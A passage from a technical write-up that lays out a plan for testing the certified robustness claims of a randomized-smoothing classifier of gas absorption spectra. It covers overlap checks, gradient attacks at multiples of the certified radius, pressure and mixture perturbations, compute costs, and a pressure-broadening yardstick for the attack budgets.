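4. **Look for overlapping certificates.** If the classifier gives two spectra different answers, their certified radii cannot add up to more than the distance between them. Checking all 12,090 pairs needs no attack, and an overlap means that at least one certificate is wrong.
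5. **Attack inside the radius.** Run the averaged gradient attack at 0.9 times each radius, making the copies in exactly the way the vote does. Attack both votes, so that the noise-only vote serves as a control in the way that the single rotation did for Fischer and colleagues.
6. **Attack outside the radius.** Use 1, 1.1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 times each radius, then fixed budgets of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 and 2. Aim at each of the eleven wrong gases in turn and confirm every success with a new vote.
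7. **Change the physical conditions.** Simulate each gas at steps of 0.1 Torr, add baseline shifts, and add small amounts of each of the other gases. Absorbances add when gases mix without reacting, so the last test is also an ordinary additive perturbation.

With 1,000 copies per gradient, 100 steps and five restarts, the fixed budgets require about 6 billion gradient calculations for the 156 spectra. At 100,000 a second, that takes about 17 hours. The tester can shorten the run by saving the smallest successful perturbation for each spectrum and skipping any larger budgets.

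The results at the two kinds of budget would point to different explanations.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| At 0.9 times the radius, the attack breaks the full vote but not the noise-only vote | Broadening, rescaling or a varying noise level has invalidated the certificates |
| At 0.9 times the radius, it breaks both votes | The code has a fault, such as a wrong σ |
| At 1.1 times the radius, it breaks nearly every spectrum | The boundaries are almost flat and the certificates are tight |
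| At 2 times the radius, it breaks very few | The certificates are conservative or the attack is weak |

If the attack breaks none of the 35 measured spectra that VOC-certifire reportedly classified correctly, the true break rate could still be about 8%, or higher if spectra of the same gas tend to fail together. Testing simulated spectra can reduce this uncertainty only for simulated data. Simulated spectra at neighbouring pressures are also nearly identical, so hundreds more would add little information.

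### Pressure as a yardstick

The tester can judge the budgets by comparing them with the ℓ2 distance between two spectra of the same gas at different pressures. Sy and colleagues plot all twelve gases at 0.5 and 16 Torr, so the tester can use those two pressures for every gas. The tester should normalise both spectra as the classifier does before computing the distance.

A single absorption line shows how large this distance can be. When collisions dominate, a line has a Lorentzian shape, and its width is proportional to the pressure. Let w₁ and w₂ be its half-widths at the two pressures, measured in readings, and rescale both lines to a height of 1. If the lines are at least about one reading wide, the distance between them is approximately

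|w₂ − w₁| · √(π / (2(w₁ + w₂))).

Increasing the half-width from one reading to two gives a distance of about 0.72. For four equally tall lines that do not overlap, the distance is twice as large, or 1.45. This exceeds the 0.95 limit on the certificates, so no certificate at σ = 0.25 could cover this change in pressure. The classifier may still handle it correctly, as its 99% accuracy across the pressure range suggests.

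Suppose the distance for ethanol is 1.45 and an attack succeeds with a budget of 0.5. The classifier then tolerates a large natural change but not a deliberate one about a third of the size. The tester should also check the pressures in between, because the classifier can be correct at both ends and still be wrong at some point between them.

The useful range of budgets ends at half the distance to the nearest spectrum of a different gas, because a budget that large can make the two gases indistinguishable, as with the two lipids. If the spectra are 1.2 apart, the tester should mark 0.6 on the graph of accuracy against budget and treat failures beyond it as a check that the attack works.
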